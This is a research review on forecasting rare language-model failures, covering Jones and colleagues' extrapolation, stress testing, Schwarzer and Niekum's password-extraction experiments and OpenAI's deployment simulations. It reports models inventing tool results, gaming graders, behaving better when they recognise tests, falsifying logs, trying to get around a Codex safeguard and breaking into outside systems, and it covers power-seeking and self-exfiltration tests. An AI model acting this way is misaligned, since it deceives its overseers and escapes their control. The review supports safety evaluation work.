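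For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, so it is three quarters as large. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| One prompt in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
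| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. If the riskiest prompt in the test had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, the last row would be 1 in 17. Fitting the line to ten prompts instead of two reduces this problem but does not remove it.

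The method also needs test prompts that come close to causing the failure. In system B, a test without the bad prompt gives 1,000 elicitation probabilities of exactly zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

Sampling is a slow way to measure very small probabilities, since a failure with a probability of one in a million takes about a million runs to appear once. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose a specific harmful sentence and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies other ways to directly estimate the probability of a specific output when that probability is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

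### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments concerned dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological subjects. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each subject. The group tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models Anthropic had trained them from. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts and checked them on sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one failure.

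Another experiment tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model copying its weights or important information elsewhere). The group gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and measured how likely it was to pick the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions.

For comparison, they used a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

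| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

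The line did better on every measure, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. The errors varied widely, and 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method gives no margin of error, so a developer cannot tell beforehand whether a particular forecast is close or far off.

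The line's average error in forecasting the highest probability fell from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. The line also underestimated the risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the baseline.

The probability of one sentence is an imperfect measure of danger because a model can give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast when the riskiest prompt would produce harmful replies more than 50% of the time. This check is closer to measuring real harm, but it is still indirect because a reply can contain the key term and be wrong or useless.

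### The same-distribution assumption

All these forecasts assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments met this condition because the group generated one large set of prompts for each behaviour and divided it into test and deployment sets. The experiments therefore tested the forecasts under a change in the number of prompts, but not under a change in the kind of prompt.

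Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small beta test, much as OpenAI measures failure rates on real conversations. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that people may find new uses for a more capable model.

A random split can make forecasting look easier than it is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, put 30% of the 7,725 prompts in the test set, and reliably forecast the worst risk in the remaining 70%. But with so many paraphrases per request, almost every request must have appeared in both sets. The result is therefore good evidence about new wordings of known requests but weak evidence about new requests.

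### Multiplying a failure rate by the number of requests

When failures do appear in the test, a developer can use a simpler forecast, in which the expected number of incidents is the failure rate times the number of requests. Broadwater (2026) takes this approach in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowing the idea of stress testing from electronics. He ran 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five in each of 18 risk categories, 100 times each at temperature zero, for 9,000 outputs per model. GPT-4o mini graded the outputs.

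The projection depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 requests | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 1,262 | 5,361 |
| Also failing to refuse explicitly | 1,715 | 19,504 |
| Also gibberish | 7,821 | 19,504 |

Gemma looks from 2.5 to 11 times as risky as GPT-OSS, depending on how failure is defined. A reply that avoids a harmful request without openly refusing it counts as a failure in the second and third rows, although many developers would accept such a reply.

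The expected number of incidents does not depend on the runs being independent, although Broadwater says the projection assumes they are. If failures cluster, the actual count varies more around the same average. Independence matters more for how precisely the test estimates the failure rate. If all 9,000 runs were independent, Gemma's rate of 19.5% would have a 95% interval of about 19% to 20%. If each prompt instead gave the same result every time, the test would amount to 90 observations, and the interval would be about 11% to 28%. At temperature zero, the second case is probably closer to the truth.

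The larger problem is that the 90 prompts come from a set of risky requests, so the projection describes 100,000 requests of that kind, spread evenly over the 18 categories. If only one request in 1,000 in actual use were like these, and the rest never failed, Gemma would have about 20 incidents per 100,000 requests instead of 19,504. Failure rates also depend on settings such as temperature. GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8.

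Broadwater argues that running each prompt only a few times hides such failures, since Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 on the same prompts with three runs each. But using three runs instead of 100 changes the average score only by chance. Under the paper's conversion from grades to scores, Gemma's grades over 100 runs would give about 0.88, and the gap is too large to be chance. The two stages probably differed in something besides the number of runs, perhaps the grading. More runs can still reveal prompts that fail only occasionally.

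This kind of projection cannot forecast a failure that the test never produced, because any number of requests times zero is zero.

### Training a model to fail predictably

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested Jones and colleagues' method on real prompts and found that it often underestimated the risk. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. They made each forecast from 44 prompts, and tested 11 open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were worst, the highest actual probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

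One possible cause is a rare, risky kind of prompt that the small test misses. No forecasting method can predict the effect of such prompts if the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals nothing about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the method:

1. Split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set.
2. Forecast the highest risks in the deployment set from the test set.
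3. Compare the forecast with the actual risks, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.
4. Repeat with a new split.

A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In an early version without a safeguard against this, forecasts improved, but the highest probability of failure rose from 11% to more than 50%. The main version therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

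In the main language-model experiment, the system prompt contains a password that the model must never reveal, and each user prompt tries to extract it. A test set has 44 prompts and a deployment set has 891. About 0.3% of the prompts are especially strong attacks, so a test set usually contains none and a deployment set usually contains at least one. For passwords that Schwarzer and Niekum had not used in training, the average squared error for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell from 3.08 to 0.07, which reduced the typical error from a factor of about 57 to less than 2.

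Training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. At such tiny probabilities, it hardly matters whether a forecast is wrong by a factor of two or 50. Training the model simply to leak less reduced the risk by about as much, although it improved the forecasts far less.

The training score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this in a 4-billion-parameter version by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model leaked it in none.

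Their first attempt on the toxic WildChat prompts broke the models, which answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. The two researchers do not count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence. A gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. These results are better evidence that the idea can work on real prompts, but they cover only Qwen3-0.6B and offensive first words.

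### When the kinds of prompt change

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested what happens when the test and deployment prompts differ. In the password game, they took the test prompts only from the mildest of five attack families and the deployment prompts from the other four. For the original model, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error grew from a factor of 57 to about 5,000. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

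Training with the same division between families reduced the squared error to 0.455, which means forecasts were typically off by a factor of about five. This training required examples of the deployment families. It could help a developer that expects certain attacks and needs repeated forecasts from small, mild tests. The experiment did not include any kind of attack that the developer had not foreseen.

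A developer cannot rule out such a problem by showing that the test and deployment prompts are similar overall. Suppose two of a deployment's million prompts use a new attack that always works, and the rest match the test prompts perfectly. A measure of overall similarity would show almost no difference, yet the highest risk for any prompt is 100%. Schwarzer and Niekum prove this in general for two common measures of the difference between distributions.

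A limit on how much more common risky prompts can become is more useful. If, for every high risk threshold, prompts above it are at most ten times as common in use as in the test, a developer can allow for the shift by forecasting for ten times as many prompts. A deployment of one million prompts would need a forecast for ten million. The developer has to justify the factor of ten, and the forecast can still be wrong for the usual reasons. No such factor exists for an attack that never occurs in the test distribution.

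## OpenAI's simulated deployments: forecasting misbehaviour before release

Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts became much less accurate when the test prompts were of a different kind from those in use. A company that already has a model in use can reduce this mismatch by testing its next model on people's conversations with the current one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this and compares the forecasts with what happened after release.

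### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
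4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions for the graders. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The sampled conversations supply the mix of inputs, q, in the formula for the failure rate in use, and the new model's replies supply the failure probabilities, f. If a grader flags 20 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is about 10 per 100,000. To avoid forecasts of exactly zero, the group adds half a case to each count, so if none of the 200,000 replies is flagged, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000.

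The third step includes an audit because a fixed list of tests misses misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 200,000 each were with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining users.

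The group tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the group registered its forecasts and three hypotheses on 6 March 2026, before the release. The hypotheses were that the simulation would predict better than assuming rates stay the same, that it would predict better than OpenAI's existing tests, and that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear above a set frequency. The group then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

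### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's existing tests, Challenging Prompts, use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine of the 20 categories. The group compared them with the simulation on 13 cases in which the misbehaviour rate in one of these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

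Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism. The extremism prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the four models, so the forecast was no change, which the group counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven times out of ten. The simulation's forecasts for extremism rested on very few cases, since a typical forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 amounts to two or three cases in 200,000 replies.

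The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning contradicts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
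| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. It was also well below GPT-5.2's actual rate, so a developer might have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 across all 60 forecasts, with 1 being a perfect straight-line relationship.

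The correlation is weak evidence of whether the simulation is worth running, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

The registered test compared these two methods more strictly and found no overall advantage for the simulation (p = 0.66). It scored each forecast by how improbable the forecast made the actual number of cases:

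score = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number that the grader flagged. A lower score is better. Errors on common kinds of misbehaviour tend to affect the score most. The simulation's good forecast of invented tool results roughly offset its loss on contradicted facts. It scored worse overall mostly because of calculator hacking, without which the two methods would have scored almost the same.

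The simulation forecast rates more accurately than assuming no change did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in three of the nine whose rates changed less. Williams and colleagues think the simulation has a constant bias that matters most when little has changed. However, assuming no change will inevitably do poorly on categories chosen because their rates changed, and a developer does not know beforehand which categories those will be.

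The simulation estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts did for six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The group does not count this as confirmation of its hypothesis, because it corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results. That correction made the results less favourable to the simulation, as did correcting a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate in the other test from 74 to 268 per 100,000.

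As predicted, an audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new misbehaviour. This result covers only behaviour that occurs at least about three times in 100,000. At that frequency, a sample of 700,000 should contain about 20 cases, and would contain fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. The group assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that occurs ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit, run on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release.

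### Old conversations or an unrealistic simulation?

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 in the simulator again after its release, this time on its own users' conversations. The rate in this replay connects the forecast with the actual rate:

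forecast / actual = (forecast / replay) × (replay / actual)

The forecast and the replay use the same model and simulator, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. Comparing the replay with the actual rate shows the effect of the simulator, because both involve the same model and the same kind of conversations.

For example, suppose the actual rate is 30 per 100,000, the replay gives 3 and the forecast was 2. The simulator caused an error of a factor of 10 and the older conversations a factor of 1.5, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 15. The two errors can also cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation was realistic.

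With a perfect simulator, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so flaws in the simulator must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The group suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from the system that serves users, a mismatch it has since corrected. Some tools, such as web search, are also hard to reproduce because their results keep changing. Calculator hacking requires the browser, so it may be especially sensitive to such differences.

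The small effect of older conversations is encouraging, but these models came out a few months apart in much the same product. The result may not hold when a new model can do things the old one could not.

Misbehaviour rates for the same model typically varied more from week to week than they did between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the latest conversations, which fits Thomas and colleagues' finding that recent scores predict better than old ones.

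### Models that recognize a test

Real conversations also make a test harder for the model to recognize. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched it for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge the answer.

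| Sign of awareness | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Remarks about being in an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2–26.8%, alignment tests only |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests included SWE-bench, a mathematics competition, and tests for scheming and reward hacking. The copy's reasoning usually cited obvious features of the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". When the copy misclassified real use as a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

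If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the test and deployment distributions differ in a way that more tasks cannot fix. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of replies when a conversation looks real, but in only 0.1% when it looks like a test. If the model recognizes 99% of the test tasks, the measured rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.109%

If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is

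0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.955%

The test understates the rate of misbehaviour almost ninefold, and adding more tasks that the model can recognize as tests doesn't correct this. Reweighting the results helps little when hardly any of the tasks look real to the model. A simulation gives about the right rate if the model suspects a test as often in the simulation as in real use, even when nobody knows how that suspicion changes its behaviour.

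In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found models less accurate at this. They gave 12 models 746 conversations from tests and real use. The models' AUROC for telling the two apart, the same measure used for the sepsis alarm, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Newer models from each of the three large developers did better than older ones. The choice of question mattered too. GPT-5.4 almost never called one set of coding tasks a test when asked about the motive behind the request, but usually did when asked where the conversation came from.

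Asking the question directly probably gives an upper limit on awareness, since a model that cannot tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly.

Li and colleagues also found that how real a conversation looks depends on which model wrote the replies. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most realistic to every model they tested, and replacing the last few messages did not remove the effect. In a deployment simulation, the old model writes all the replies except the last, so the new model may detect that it did not write them. Williams and colleagues' comparison could not reveal this, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations.

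### Does recognizing a test change behaviour?

A model may recognize a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether recognition has an effect, researchers have altered models' internal activations, edited their written reasoning, and compared conversations with and without remarks about a test.

In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that this happened only in some cases. Suppressing these features may also have affected more than the model's awareness of tests, because suspicion of fake content can be a reason for caution in real use.

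Other experiments differ in the size and even the direction of the effect they found. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered activations in several models and found that safety-related behaviour shifted by different amounts and in different directions. It also cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing remarks about a test in a model's reasoning changed how often the model took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits in open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. It may be that the answers were fixed before the models produced the remarks.

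Comparisons without such edits also give mixed results. Bharadwaj summarizes research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models remark on being tested more often, and that this makes them look safer than they are. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, which found a compliance gap of more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models.

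A developer therefore cannot apply one correction to every model, or assume that a model's output will show when it has recognized a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of six models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, most open-weight models almost never mentioned being tested, and awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was.

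Training can increase this kind of reasoning without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a part of OpenAI o3's training that aimed only to increase capability. During that part, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one scenario that tests whether a model will falsify logs, metagaming later fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

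*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model seemed to recognize the test.

### Imitating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but replaying a coding agent's work may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. The files may have changed since the original session, and an unreleased model with access to real systems could do the damage that the test is meant to forecast, so the need for containment limits how realistic a live test can be. In 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's real systems, and OpenAI has since used the incident to design a new test.

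Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each session, and GPT-5.4 made up the tools' responses with the help of:

- the original session, so that an identical tool call could get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands
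- a database of earlier tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they gave another copy of GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

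The 49.5% shows only that this judge could not tell the endings apart. Another judge might, because the imitator and this judge were the same model and may have had the same blind spots. Imitation is also harder when the new model takes different actions from the old one, because the original session then contains fewer useful responses. This matters because a new model's most worrying actions may well be ones that the old model never tried.

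As a more direct check, the group replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions. For GPT-5.5, the simulation forecast more misbehaviour in most categories.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol tried to get around one of Codex's safeguards in 5% of cases, and Astra never did.

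Companies that build products on other developers' models can simulate tools too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents with made-up tool responses in the same format as real ones. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems and keeping them consistent. The bank uses the simulation to screen out bad versions but bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

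### Audits with public conversations

Outside auditors cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, the public collection that Seegmiller and Preum used to study changes in prompts. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could use WildChat to estimate roughly how common a problem is, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

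In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools. This is unsurprising because WildChat conversations are mostly short and involve no tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

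Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to judge dishonesty. When the graders could not see this reasoning, the average forecast error for the dishonesty categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models.

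That agreement is surprising, since most WildChat conversations are mundane. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely measure general quality, such as how often a model invents facts, rather than its tendency towards rarer and more serious misbehaviour. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Nobody has checked the rates for other companies' models against private conversations, as OpenAI did for its own models.

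### Limits of the simulation

All the evidence on forecast accuracy comes from OpenAI's study of its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat the main analysis without the private conversations.

The graders are another weakness, because the same ones produce both the forecast and the "actual" rate. If a grader misses half of all cases before and after release, the forecast can look perfect while the true rate is twice as high. GPT-5 Thinking graded models from its own family, so it may overlook faults it shares with them. OpenAI had checked the graders for its earlier system cards, but several rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal dishonesty. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model's monitorability (how well its reasoning reveals misbehaviour) is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If so, these graders may miss more cases in newer models.

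The method also simulates only one reply at a time. If a new model flattered users slightly more in each message, a user might become convinced of a bad idea after 20 messages. The simulation would never produce that conversation, because all the earlier replies come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, the group found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

People may also start to use a more capable model for new purposes, such as paying bills, that appear in no old conversation.

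OpenAI also does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, misbehaviour just below that limit could happen about 12,500 times a day. Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, which is a form of importance weighting. OpenAI has since introduced LASER, which uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating. Neither approach can find a failure that no old conversation would trigger, so OpenAI still uses adversarial tests.
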